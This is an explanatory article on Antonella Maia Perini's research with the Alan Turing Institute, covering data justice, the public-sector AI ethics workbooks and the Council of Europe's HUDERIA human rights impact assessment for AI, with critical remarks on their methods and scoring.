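# Antonella Maia Perini's work on AI ethics, impact assessment and governance

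## Perini's career and her data justice research

Antonella Maia Perini is a policy researcher from Argentina who works on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). She produced most of her published work with the ethics team of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It includes research on data justice, a series of workbooks on AI ethics for public bodies, and two 2024 papers on generative AI. The same team wrote the 2021 proposal behind HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's non-binding method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Her work matters to AI governance mainly because much of it consists of questions and procedures for the officials and developers who decide whether to build a system and on what terms.

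Before working on AI, Perini studied international relations. She holds a bachelor's degree in the subject from the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina and a master's, on Europe and Latin America, from the University of Bologna, according to *Antonella Perini*, her former-student profile at the Oxford Internet Institute. She studied for an MSc at the institute from October 2019 to August 2021. Earlier, she worked at Asuntos del Sur, a civil society organisation, as a research assistant from August 2015 and as co-coordinator of a project on political innovation in Latin America from March 2016. These dates come from ICANNWiki's *Antonella Maia Perini*, an undated profile that also lists her in the fellowship programme of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names.

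In June 2024, Perini's entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, listed nine items, all from 2021 or later (it omits one of the two 2024 papers). David Leslie is first author of seven. Perini is third on three of the nine and lower on the rest. Eight have ten or more authors, and author lists that long do not show who contributed which idea.

The Alan Turing Institute's ethics researchers write guidance on data and AI and work with the kinds of organisation that might use it. Two of them, Mhairi Aitken and Ann Borda, have written with Perini. The Institute lists Aitken, a sociologist, in its Public Policy Programme. Borda collaborates with public agencies, civil society groups, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, according to King's College London's *Ann Borda*. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including the UK and Turkey, and is separate from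 the European Union. Its court in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Much of the team's guidance involves impact assessment, a structured process for finding, judging and reducing the harms a project may cause, ideally before anyone uses it. One example is the data protection impact assessment, which European law requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

### Labels on state-backed media

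Perini's earliest paper in the dblp list, *Look Who's Watching* (Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini, 2021), is about a small transparency measure rather than impact assessment. In February 2018 YouTube began placing a notice under videos from broadcasters that receive government or public money, at first only for viewers in the United States. The paper tests whether the notice changed how viewers responded.

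They chose five channels: Al Jazeera English (Qatar), CGTN (China), RT (Russia), TRT World (Turkey) and Voice of America (United States). For each channel, they took the three most-discussed videos from each of the three days before the change and the three days after. They left out 2 February because YouTube had not published the hour the notice went live. That gave 88 videos and 8,071 comments, all posted by the end of the month. Three people sorted the comments into supportive, critical and neutral. They checked their consistency on a quarter of the comments, and agreement was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect).

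Critical comments rose from 27.9% to 44.8% of the total on TRT World. They fell from 34.6% to 25.4% on Al Jazeera English and from 19.6% to 16.1% on RT. CGTN and Voice of America showed no statistically significant change. RT, which Bradshaw and colleagues treat as a known propaganda outlet, drew less criticism after YouTube labelled it. The odds of a comment attacking RT itself as a source fell further, by roughly 70%. Bradshaw and colleagues report a 30% fall in critical comments in general on RT, but their odds ratio of 0.78 is a 22% fall in the odds.

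RT's likes also fell, from 18.4 per thousand views to 7.1, the only change in likes that the authors count as significant. This result deserves some doubt because the preprint reports a t-statistic of −1.99 with a p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if nothing had really changed) of 0.006, and a t-statistic of that size cannot produce a p-value below about 0.046.

The authors explain the RT results by suggesting that the channel had two audiences: casual viewers, who saw the notice and stopped clicking "like", and committed viewers, who write most of the comments and who ignored the notice and rallied behind the channel. This is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. Nobody knows which commenters lived in the United States and saw the label, and there is no unlabelled channel for comparison. The news also changed between the two periods. Syrian rebels shot down a Russian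 pilot on 3 February, the first day of the "after" window, and the incident is among the topics of the sampled videos. Sympathy for the pilot could have softened the comments on RT even without a label. The authors do control for how political each video was, on a three-step scale, but that scale does not distinguish between different war stories.

Their advice that platforms should test labels and publish the results still holds despite these doubts. They also object that labelling leaves viewers to sort good information from bad and relieves the platform of its editorial responsibility. Perini's next project centres on who carries the burden and who has the power to shift it.

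### The data justice project

Data justice is the study of how fairly people are treated when data is collected and used, with attention to power and history. Academics began using the term around 2014 because they were frustrated with a debate that focused on privacy, security and individual rights. In 2017 the scholar Linnet Taylor grouped the early work under three headings: visibility (including both privacy and being represented in data at all), engagement with technology, and non-discrimination.

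The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which fourteen countries and the European Union founded in 2020, wanted broader and more practical work on data justice. Its Data Governance Working Group and the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal commissioned the Turing team to produce a literature review, a collection of cases, and guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. Twelve partner organisations from Africa, the Americas, Asia and Oceania tested the drafts with people in their own countries.

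In their review, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) argue that the first data justice scholars took too narrow a view in three ways. They relied on Western ideas of justice, although traditions such as Ubuntu in southern Africa start from relations between people rather than the individual. They treated "big data" as a break with the past, although slaveholders in the United States had already used records to increase the output of enslaved workers, and nineteenth-century statisticians had supplied numbers used to support eugenics. They also let academics define data justice with little input from the people affected by data systems.

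The historical point is the best supported of these. The team's own survey supports the argument less well. It drew 28 responses, including those of the partner organisations, and 21 of the respondents held an advanced degree, which is an odd sample for a project meant to include views from outside academia. Of the 28, 26 agreed or strongly agreed that Taylor's definition captured what they meant by data justice. "Power" became one of the ten most common words respondents used for the idea only after the survey had shown them examples of data justice activism. Leslie and colleagues nonetheless cite the survey as evidence that Taylor's framing may lack nuance. Some written comments do criticise the framing for how it handles colonial history and for treating people as passive, but they come from a few well-educated volunteers.

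What the team offers in place of a new definition is six "pillars", meant as aids to reflection.

Power comes first, which means asking who controls data and on what terms, and then challenging that control where it harms people. Some power is easy to see, as when a government agency acts on a risk score about a citizen. A company can also set the agenda by lobbying for light regulation, so that everyone else must choose among options it finds acceptable. Power can work through ideas too, when people come to accept an arrangement that hurts them. The least visible kind is what the authors, following Michel Foucault, call normalising power, in which scientific classification makes the existing order seem natural.

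The equity pillar covers whether to collect data at all. Better data will not make a system with an unjust purpose just, and an oppressive regime may do more damage with a flawless system than with a faulty one. The pillar also covers how statistics portray people. The authors argue that if a government measures an Indigenous community only by its deprivation and dysfunction, the statistics will tend to entrench the disadvantage they describe.

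Access is about who can benefit from data, which requires skills, money and infrastructure as well as published files. Identity is about how people are categorized. A form that sorts people into "white" and "non-white", for example, erases distinctions that matter to them. Participation means that affected people share in deciding what to build, and can refuse to take part when doing so would only make a bad project look respectable. Under knowledge, the authors ask data scientists to give weight to lived experience and local understanding, and to open expert claims to public challenge.

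### A land registry in Karnataka

The pillars are rather abstract when stated like this, and the cases collected in *Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022), on which Perini is third author, help. *Data Justice Stories* gathers data practices that critics regard as harmful and then, at more than twice the length, describes groups that organise against such practices. Activists were doing this work for years before academics had a name for it, and the authors present their own theory as partly an effort to catch up.

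One of the harmful cases is Bhoomi, a digital registry of land rights, tenancy and crops in the Indian state of Karnataka. The state's revenue department developed it for taxation, and anyone can now consult it online or at internet kiosks. It was meant to make official records more uniform and easier to obtain.

Critics argue that the registry has disenfranchised Dalits, whom the Hindu caste hierarchy places lowest. Dalits have long-standing claims to land, but many of these rest on informal and historical knowledge rather than official documents. A relational database stores its contents in fixed fields, so it omits claims that cannot fill them, and officials or rival claimants can then dismiss those claims more easily. Open publication may make things worse because using the registry takes computing and interpretive skills, which are more common among people who already have social standing.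 Property developers reportedly use it a great deal.

Leslie and colleagues tag the case with every pillar except participation. Knowledge and access seem the most relevant. Bhoomi could pass an ordinary data quality check, because every entry in it might be accurate. The problems are which claims the designers made it possible to enter and who can use the result.

### What developers would do differently

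*Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) turns the pillars into tasks for developers. The guide is a consultation draft for data-driven systems with or without machine learning, so a registry like Bhoomi falls within its scope.

Most of the changes come before anyone writes code. The team first asks whether the problem needs a technical solution at all. It then begins a stakeholder engagement process (SEP), in which it identifies affected people and decides how far to involve them. The members outline the system and its setting, list who might gain or lose, and consider which rights are at stake. They also examine their own backgrounds for blind spots, an exercise called positionality reflection. Then they choose a level of involvement. From least to most involved, the team can inform people, for instance by newsletter, consult them, work with them as partners, or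 let them make decisions, perhaps through a citizens' jury. A low-stakes tool that does not directly affect people's lives may need little of this process.

The guide is most concrete about the next step, defining the problem. A council might, for example, want a model to predict which children are "at risk". No dataset records that directly, so the developers need a stand-in, such as whether a child enters care within six months of a social worker's visit. Leslie and colleagues want the team and the people affected to discuss whether that stand-in is reasonable. This discussion matters because a model can predict entry into care very well and still reproduce any faults in past decisions about care.

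During development, the team checks whether its categories leave anyone out and whether its variables describe marginalised groups only by what they lack. It also makes its labelling decisions available to the communities concerned. After launch, users need a way to challenge the system, and people who have experienced its effects help to evaluate the harms, including unforeseen ones. A team building Bhoomi this way would have had to ask whose claims were undocumented before it fixed the database's fields.

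But a team could work through the whole list of questions, record some uncomfortable answers and ship the same system. The authors call their questions "reflective tools" and say that some of them do not assume a direct answer. One example is to identify the interests of whoever controls the digital infrastructure a project depends on, which they concede may be hidden. An engineer cannot write a test for that, and a purchasing officer would struggle to put it in a contract.

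The authors respond that data justice depends on context. They offer the pillars as an introduction to critical practice, deliberately avoid prescriptions, and treat a question without a ready answer as a starting point for further inquiry. The partner organisations' reports offer some support for this approach. The partner in Pakistan pointed out that Urdu has no word for "data", and in some places people associated "justice" with courts, police and memories of state violence. Given these differences, a single international checklist would probably not have worked well.

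This answers only part of the objection, because a particular project can still make binding commitments even though countries differ. Officials in Karnataka, for example, could agree with residents that a registry will not replace the old records until there is a way to enter undocumented claims in it. The guide includes methods for reaching such an agreement, but the team decides whether to make one.

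The partners also doubted that people could act on the pillars when most technological power lies outside their countries. Developers may have to compromise under market pressure, policy experts have no jurisdiction over foreign companies, and marginalised people lack the resources to organise. Leslie and colleagues recorded this concern but made no recommendation to address it. When partners objected that the project had turned attention away from data protection, which remains vital where states use data for repression, they accepted that data protection belongs within data justice.

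## The Turing workbooks on AI ethics for public bodies

The Turing team's eight workbooks for civil servants are more procedural than the data justice guides, which gave developers questions to think about. A project team fills in set forms at set points and chooses a date to fill them in again.

The workbooks grew out of the UK's official guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector, which David Leslie wrote. The Institute's Public Policy Programme published the guidance in 2019 with the government's Office for AI and the Government Digital Service. The National AI Strategy of 2021 called for an update, and the team spent the next two years turning the guidance into a training course, as Leslie, Rincón and colleagues recount in the introductory workbook, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2023). The workbooks combine explanation with group exercises, and each one after the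 introduction draws its examples from a single field, such as healthcare or policing. A civil servant acting as an "AI Ethics Champion" can run the exercises as workshops for colleagues. The advice applies to systems that public bodies buy as well as those they build.

The team launched the series on 2 November 2023 at Queen Mary University of London, on the second day of the UK government's AI Safety Summit. It published four workbooks that year and planned the other four for 2024, according to The Embassy of Good Science, a wiki on research ethics.

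Perini is the fourth named author of the introduction, both sustainability workbooks, the fairness workbook and the safety workbook. The team also posted the first four to a preprint server in March 2024. The author lists run to as many as thirteen names, so it is hard to tell from them what she did. In *AI at a Turning Point*, Queen Mary University of London's record of the launch, Perini describes how the team worked with the bodies that piloted the workbooks, including the Ministry of Justice, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection. The Alan Turing Institute credits her with leading this work with outside partners.

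The Ministry tested the sustainability workbooks, the EHRC tested the introduction, and the ICO tested the fairness workbook. Both regulators also wrote passages for the fairness workbook. The pilots helped the team learn what public bodies needed and what support the Institute could offer. The launch record has no detail on what participants criticised, so it is unclear how much the text changed as a result.

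### Values drawn from harms

The method starts in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023). "Sustainability" here mainly means that a system's effects on people and communities stay acceptable for as long as it runs, and the environment is one concern among many.

Leslie and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a list of values that every culture accepts. They start instead from four hazards of AI and match a value to each, drawing on bioethics and human rights. They call these the SUM Values because they are meant to "support, underwrite, and motivate" responsible work. Respect for the dignity of individuals addresses the loss of autonomy, and connecting with each other openly and sincerely addresses the loss of human contact. Care for everyone's wellbeing addresses faulty or misused systems, and protecting justice and the public interest addresses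 bias.

One of their examples covers all four values. Suppose psychiatrists use a system that analyses a patient's speech and suggests follow-up questions. A patient who dislikes the automatic analysis loses some autonomy (respect), and the conversation with the doctor may suffer (connect). If the developers trained the system on poor data, its errors could harm the patient (care). If the data came from one part of the population, the errors could fall unfairly on everyone else (protect). The last two values overlap a good deal, but this matters little because they are prompts for discussion and nobody has to score them.

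### A borough short of homes

The main exercise puts participants in the planning office of a fictional borough with a housing crisis. The council wants 10,000 new homes in ten years, half of them affordable. At present, planners take up to ten months to allocate sites and consider only those that developers, landowners and estate agents put forward. Each building application then takes up to three months. The council suggests a machine learning model that would classify every site in the area as suitable or unsuitable for housing. Planners would still review the suitable sites and consult the public on them. But once they had accepted a site, its neighbours would lose their say on individual applications, and the planners would have two working weeks to check each one.

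Participants take this proposal through the three steps of the stakeholder engagement process (SEP), which the data justice guides also use.

In the first, the team describes the project and lists the people it may affect. It pays attention to characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010, such as age and disability, and to other sources of vulnerability, such as homelessness. It uses the SUM Values to consider likely harms and benefits. Then it judges each group's "salience", which depends on the interests and rights at stake, the group's influence and the urgency of its claims.

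The exercise includes practice profiles of residents. Hayley lives in an overcrowded flat with her family of five. The model could get her a home sooner, but perhaps one far from her autistic son's specialist school. Ali, who is 17, helps run a community garden that the model might mark as building land. Tom owns commercial property and wants to sell some of it. Participants ask who has the greatest needs, who could suffer the worst harm and who has the least influence. Hayley and Ali should rank well above Tom on these questions.

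The second step is positionality reflection, in which team members compare their personal characteristics, education, work, social background and institution with those of the people affected. The planning lead and the data scientist both live outside the invented borough. The product manager, who proposed the project, has long wanted to move into AI work. A facilitator records the team's strengths as hot air lifting a balloon and its limitations as sandbags, and lists the viewpoints the team lacks.

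That list is the useful product because it tells the team whom to talk to. The guidance for facilitators is cruder in places. It sorts people into advantaged and disadvantaged groups by characteristics such as age, religion and national origin, and a team could spend the whole session on those categories without mentioning that the product manager's career may benefit if the project goes ahead. But Leslie and colleagues make the good point that a diverse team gains little if the people with relevant experience are all junior and cannot make decisions.

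In the third step, the team chooses among the same four levels of involvement as in the data justice guides, from informing people to letting them decide. It should share more control when the possible harm is greater and when more viewpoints are missing from the team. It then picks a method it can afford. An online survey is cheap, but it misses people without internet access, and the team fixes the questions in advance. A citizens' jury costs much more, but it brings together 12 to 24 people for two to seven days, and they can come up with ideas the team never considered.

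The team records all this in a Project Summary Report, which it revises after every impact assessment.

### Assessing the same system again and again

*AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) covers the stakeholder impact assessment (SIA), in which the team examines a system's possible harms and benefits, with the people affected where appropriate. The team does this during design, after training and testing the model, and repeatedly after launch. The SIA supplements the data protection and equality assessments that the law already requires of public bodies.

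During design, the team asks whether it needs AI at all, whether it has defined the model's target fairly, and how the system might affect individuals and society. The question about the target is useful for the housing proposal. The council would train its model on 1,300 local sites, half of which it has already accepted for housing. The model's developers label the accepted sites "suitable" and the rest "unsuitable". But planners have only considered sites that somebody put forward, so some of the "unsuitable" ones may be good land that nobody proposed. A model trained on these labels would partly learn which sites property developers used to favour, although the council wants it to find the sites they missed.

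Participants then face a conflict between values. Faster approval would house people sooner but cut out consultation that builds trust between residents and the council. For such conflicts, Leslie and colleagues suggest first comparing the consequences and then asking whether a principle rules the option out. They do not say which should take priority. Each group writes a plan for balancing the values, and everyone votes on whether to build the system.

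In the script, the council goes ahead with the project whatever the vote, but with amendments. It restores the consultation with neighbours and will try the model in a small area first, expanding only after further assessments. Overriding the vote is understandable, since the exercise could not cover later stages if the project ended at the first, and it also fairly reflects how much power the assessment has.

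During development, the team makes two changes that it had not considered in the first SIA. A new planning policy allows the conversion of commercial buildings into housing, so the model now counts them as possible sites. The team also finds that the model yields too few sites because it approves only those with little green or public space, so the team deletes the variable that measures such space. The second SIA records both changes, gives local business owners higher priority and commits the team to monitoring.

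After launch, a developer applies to build on Ali's garden. George, who runs a restaurant, complains that landlords are refusing to renew leases because they can now sell to developers. Katherine, who is 73, gets a flat adapted to her disability, but the only leisure centre nearby closed last year and the model's data did not include the closure. Participants must decide whether to update the model or withdraw it. If they update it, the team restores the green space variable and refreshes the data. Building continues fast enough to meet the target, but rents keep rising and businesses keep complaining. If they withdraw it, residents get to debate what "affordable" should mean, but building slows to its old pace.

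Anyone who had read Ali's profile in Part One could have predicted the threat to his garden. The team still removed the variable that had been keeping green sites off the list, and the repeat review recorded the change but did not prevent it. A stronger review would require the team to consult affected groups again before deploying a model with a change like that. Leslie and colleagues advise involving these groups again after significant changes, but the team decides what counts as significant.

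The case for repeating the assessment is strong even when nobody alters the model. Leslie and colleagues give an example from children's social care. Some models treat a parent's own childhood in foster care as a sign of risk to the child, because past data showed a link. If foster care improves, the link weakens, and a model trained on the old data will wrongly flag parents who benefited from the better care.

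### Six kinds of fairness

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) deals with discrimination in more detail, using examples from healthcare. Its minimum standard is that a system should not lead to harassment, to worse treatment of someone because of a protected characteristic, or to rules that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. The authors then distinguish six kinds of fairness by where a problem can arise:

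- Data fairness: the data represent the people concerned and are accurate, recent and relevant.
- Application fairness: the purpose of the system is just and acceptable to the people it affects. Live facial recognition at public events might fail here however well it works.
- Model design and development fairness: the target, variables and categories do not build in discrimination.
- Metric-based fairness: the team chooses a lawful statistical measure of fairness, can justify it and makes it public.
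- System implementation fairness: staff understand the system's limits and consider each person's circumstances.
- Ecosystem fairness: the institutions and policies that shape AI research do not entrench inequality.

Separating these checks helps because a system can pass one and fail another. The workbook gives an example from research by Ziad Obermeyer and others, in which hospital administrators wanted a model to identify patients who needed extra care, and its designers used past spending as a measure of need. Less had been spent on patients from racial minorities because they had faced barriers to treatment, so the model scored them as less needy than equally sick patients from the majority. The spending records could have been flawless, like the entries in Karnataka's land registry, and the model would still have made this error because its designers chose the wrong target.

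The statistical measures are easiest to understand with numbers. Suppose a model flags patients who may have a heart condition, and a hospital tests it on two groups. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 10 |
| Ill patients flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 5 | 9 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
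| False positive rate | 5/50 = 10% | 9/90 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 40/45 = 89% | 8/17 = 47% |

The true positive rate is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. Both rates are the same for the two groups, so the model satisfies a measure called equalised odds. But it fails positive predictive value parity, which requires a flag to be equally reliable for both groups. A flagged patient in group A very likely has the condition, while a flagged patient in group B is slightly more likely to be healthy than ill. The model also fails statistical parity, which requires it to flag equal shares of each group, because it flags 45% of group A and 17% of group B. This hardly matters in a diagnosis, since group A has more illness, but it might matter a great deal if the model were choosing people for job interviews.

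Better engineering will not usually remove the conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that has the condition, then:

positive predictive value = (true positive rate × *p*) / (true positive rate × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

When *p* differs between groups but the two rates do not, the predictive values must differ, unless the model produces no false positives. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that such measures can conflict. In their heart example, however, they describe equal true positive rates as equal accuracy for positive predictions, which is closer to positive predictive value. A team that took this description literally could choose the wrong measure.

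Other measures compare individuals. Counterfactual fairness, for instance, requires that a patient get the same result as they would if they belonged to a different group. Leslie and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the team, with legal advice where necessary, and warn that no formula can determine whether a system should exist. The group measures depend on data about protected characteristics, which public bodies often lack.

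In the workbook's firmest instruction, the EHRC writes that public bodies should not use a system they expect to cause unlawful discrimination. The instruction appears in its passage on the Public Sector Equality Duty, which obliges public bodies in Great Britain, and contractors working for them, to consider how a system may affect people with protected characteristics and to monitor its effects in practice. Losing a garden is not in itself discrimination, and nothing in the SIA gives residents like Ali comparable protection.

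### The other four workbooks

The remaining workbooks add technical and managerial detail. The data stewardship workbook uses examples from policing and criminal justice, and covers the data factsheet, a running record of where a project's data came from and how the team judged their quality. *AI Safety in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2024) uses transport examples to explain four properties of a safe system: reliability, performance, robustness and security. The explainability workbook, set in social care, describes types of explanation and the tasks needed to provide them. According to the Alan Turing Institute's list of modules, the last workbook, on accountability in education, helps a team establish who is responsible at each stage of a project.

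### Engagement on a limited budget

At the launch, Cami Rincón, the second named author on the workbooks, acknowledged that stakeholder engagement is commonly talked about but often falls short in practice. Rincón, who had moved to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, also said that matching engagement to risk is hard when public bodies are short of resources.

The series recommends engagement proportionate to risk. In Part One, Leslie and colleagues warn that consultation can be "cosmetic", a way of making a finished decision look legitimate. They therefore want each team to state in advance what its engagement is for and how much influence people will have. If a lack of time or money forces a team to do less than the risk calls for, it should write down why.

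Matching the amount of public engagement to a system's risk is sensible, because a council that had to convene a citizens' jury for every piece of software would soon stop doing so. But the people who want to build the system also rate its risk, and they base their first rating on internal documents and desk research. If they rate the risk too low, they will talk to fewer residents and be less likely to hear that they were wrong. In the housing exercise, if participants choose only to inform or consult residents, the council tells them to work with residents as partners instead. A real project team may have nobody above it who would do that. One fairly easy remedy would be for someone outside the project to check the risk rating before work begins.

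At the launch, Claire Lesko of the EHRC said that some local authorities had not at first realised they were using AI. An authority in that position cannot assess a system at the design stage. Her colleague Robert Bancroft said that public bodies mostly consider equality as part of their data protection assessments. If he is right, staff are already doing one assessment as part of another, and a voluntary one like the SIA will have to compete for their time.

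There is little evidence that public bodies use the workbooks. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI*, a trade press article on the first four workbooks, relays a claim that the guidance was "now widely used", but this refers to the 2019 document. The Institute's description of the programme on the programme's website, which was still online in 2026, gives no figures on use and does not name a public body that has adopted the workbooks since the pilots. A completed SIA from a real project would be more informative than a count of downloads, because it could show whether a council had changed its plans.

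## The Council of Europe's human rights impact assessment for AI

The workbooks' stakeholder engagement process (SEP) and Project Summary Report both appeared two years earlier, in a proposal for the Council of Europe. An ad hoc committee of the Council was doing preparatory work for a treaty on AI, and it asked the Alan Turing Institute to turn an outline for a human rights impact assessment into something people could use. The Institute submitted its proposal, HUDERAF, in September 2021 as *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021).

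Perini is not one of its six authors, who are David Leslie, Christopher Burr, Mhairi Aitken, Michael Katell, Morgan Briggs and Cami Rincón. She also appears to have no publicly recorded role in the later drafting, piloting or training. Pak (2024), a legal adviser at the Council of Europe, credits the Institute in *Introducing the HUDERIA* with advising on the draft in 2022 and 2023 but names no individuals. There is a slight documented connection, since Pak lists the practical guidance from the data justice project among dozens of sources for the method.

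### Four parts and a score

HUDERAF starts with a preliminary risk analysis. The project team describes the system in a Project Summary Report and then answers questions about its setting, data, design and use. Some answers indicate a risk factor, which the authors grade as moderate, major or prohibitive. For example, if vulnerable groups could suffer disproportionately, the team records a major risk factor and must look closely at discrimination later. If the team cannot establish that the system is lawful, the instructions on the form are to stop. The team also estimates the likelihood of forty possible harms, which range from humiliation to loss of life.

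The SEP is the second part, and the impact assessment itself is the third. In 2021, the name HUDERIA referred only to this third part. In it, the team and the people affected judge together how severe each harm would be, plan how to reduce it and decide how anyone harmed can seek a remedy. In the last part, the team writes an assurance case, a structured argument that it has met goals such as safety and fairness. The team must state each goal, describe what it did to meet it and supply the evidence, so that outsiders can dispute specific claims.

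The team needs to know early on how much of this work a system deserves. For each possible harm it therefore calculates a risk index number:

risk index number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

| Component | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| Gravity, in the worst case | 1 minor or moderate; 2 serious; 3 critical; 4 catastrophic |
| People affected | 0.5 for up to 10,000; 1 for up to 100,000; 1.5 for up to 1 million; 2 for more |
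| Likelihood | 1 unlikely; 2 possible; 3 likely; 4 very likely |

The total ranges from 2.5 to 10. A score of 5 or less means low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high.

In the proposal's sample report, one harm is loss of life or of physical, psychological or moral integrity. Its gravity is catastrophic (4), the system would affect between 10,001 and 100,000 people (1), and the harm is possible (2). The total is 7, which counts as high risk. A system's highest score determines the advice for the whole project, so this team should manage every risk with full diligence and involve the public closely, for instance as partners. If the team had rated the harm "unlikely", the score would have been 6. If no other harm scored higher, the team could have taken a more targeted approach after consulting experts and stakeholders.

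Leslie and colleagues add the scores because they treat the scales as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the risk, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. They also give the number of people half the weight of the other two components. At any given likelihood, a catastrophic harm to 5,000 people therefore outranks a serious but temporary harm to two million. This seems right for human rights, since many small injuries should not easily outweigh a death.

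The treatment of likelihood is harder to defend. An unlikely catastrophe affecting more than a million people scores 7 (4 + 2 + 1), the same as a minor harm that is very likely to affect as many people (1 + 2 + 4). The first could involve deaths or the collapse of a just legal order, while the second, by the authors' definition, does not degrade anyone's dignity even temporarily. The authors reduce this problem by wanting experts and stakeholders to confirm that a harm with a high score really is unlikely, and by putting severity ahead of probability in the full assessment.

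The authors also misapply the scale. They describe a serious harm that is likely to affect at most 10,000 people as high risk, but their formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. A busy project team would probably make more mistakes of this kind.

### What the Council of Europe adopted

The ad hoc committee's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, adopted the HUDERIA Methodology on 28 November 2024. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, approved it on 26 February 2025 and approved the first set of supporting materials, the COBRA resources, on 25 February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains both the methodology and these resources.

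HUDERIA is now the name of the whole method, which still has four elements: context-based risk analysis (COBRA), stakeholder engagement, risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. It no longer includes the assurance case, and mitigation, which was part of the impact assessment in 2021, is now a separate element.

COBRA normally comes first. Its resources include the example of a national migration agency that uses AI to sort visa and citizenship applications into low, medium and high risk. The agency would first write down the system's purpose, its data, the people it could affect and who is responsible for what. It would then look for risk factors in the field where it will apply the system, such as a history of discrimination; in how developers built the system, such as outputs that no one can explain; and in how staff will use it, such as a lack of training.

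Next, the agency would list the possible harms to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and make a first estimate of four variables for each:

- Scale is the seriousness of the harm. A wrong "high risk" label might keep an applicant apart from their family.
- Scope covers how many people the harm affects, who they are and how long it lasts.
- Reversibility is the extent to which people can return to their earlier situation. An appeal might win back the visa but not the years spent waiting.
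- Probability is the chance that the harm will occur.

The first three make up severity. Reversibility is a welcome addition at this stage, because the 2021 score had no separate component for it.

COBRA ends with triage, when the agency can stop the assessment if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights. The agency should also consider "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, such as whether existing procedures would work better, whether the data are good enough and whether it has the staff to manage the risks.

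The Council of Europe offers no formula or thresholds for any of this. Users can calculate a score, draw up a matrix or rely on qualitative judgement. Its only guidance on combining the variables is that a method may take into account grave harms to a few people, mild harms to many, and long-lasting effects on institutions.

The engagement element follows much the same steps as the workbooks' SEP. In the assessment that follows, users work out how each harm could occur, look for harms they missed and revise their estimates. They also consider exposure, the share of a group that a harm would affect. People on low incomes, for example, may be highly exposed to a system that allocates public benefits, even if they are a small part of the population.

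The mitigation plan ranks avoiding the harm first, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position and, last, compensating them. The migration agency might avoid some harms by dropping the risk labels, or reduce them by having an officer review every "high risk" case. It could reopen the applications of anyone it had wrongly refused. The plan sets out who will do what and, where appropriate, how people can seek a remedy. The agency repeats the review as the system or its surroundings change, but it decides what triggers a new review, as teams do in the stakeholder impact assessment (SIA).

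The method seems to have become less demanding late in the process. In July 2024 Pak described a diligent SEP as essential and presented a mechanism for calibrating risk as part of COBRA. In the version that the committee adopted that November, users decide whether to run the SEP and may consider devising a calibration method. Pak's slides only summarise a draft, so the difference may partly be one of wording, but both changes let users do less.

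### Missing guidance and an unratified treaty

The COBRA resources are the only supporting materials that the ministers have approved. A new steering committee on digital technologies took over the rest of the work in 2026, with Leslie as an invited expert. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), dated 8 June, describes how far it had got:

| Component | Position after the April 2026 meeting |
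|---|---|
| Stakeholder engagement | Draft under revision |
| Roles and responsibilities | Discussion paper; full draft still to come |
| Procurement guidelines | Discussion paper; working group to continue |
| Compatibility with other frameworks | Under discussion; working group to continue |
| Templates and workflow | Postponed until the other parts are further along |

The committee's mandate from the Council of Europe sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the first two. The templates will come last, although they matter most to anyone who wants to carry out an assessment now. The 2021 proposal already contained templates for all four of its parts.

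HUDERIA's relationship to the treaty has also changed. Leslie and colleagues designed HUDERAF to help people comply with a binding legal framework. That framework now exists, at least on paper, as the Framework Convention, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 16 obliges the parties to manage the risks and impacts of AI systems, but the Council of Europe specifies that they need not use HUDERIA to do so and that the method is not an aid to interpreting the treaty. The preface to the COBRA resources goes further and states that HUDERIA is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention".

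The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not in force. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and the European Union, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Eunews, a news site on European affairs. The EU's ratification counts only towards the five.

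Even after the treaty takes effect, its reach over companies will vary, because each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private actors or to address the risks they pose through other measures. Norway chose to apply the principles directly, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act.

### Trials with states and companies

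In June 2023, the Council of Europe invited governments to test the draft method. Pak reports that seven states volunteered and five of them supplied a specific use of AI to test it on. The trial ran from June to early July 2024. Pak's slides do not include the states' names, descriptions of the systems or any results, so the trial shows little except that some governments were interested.

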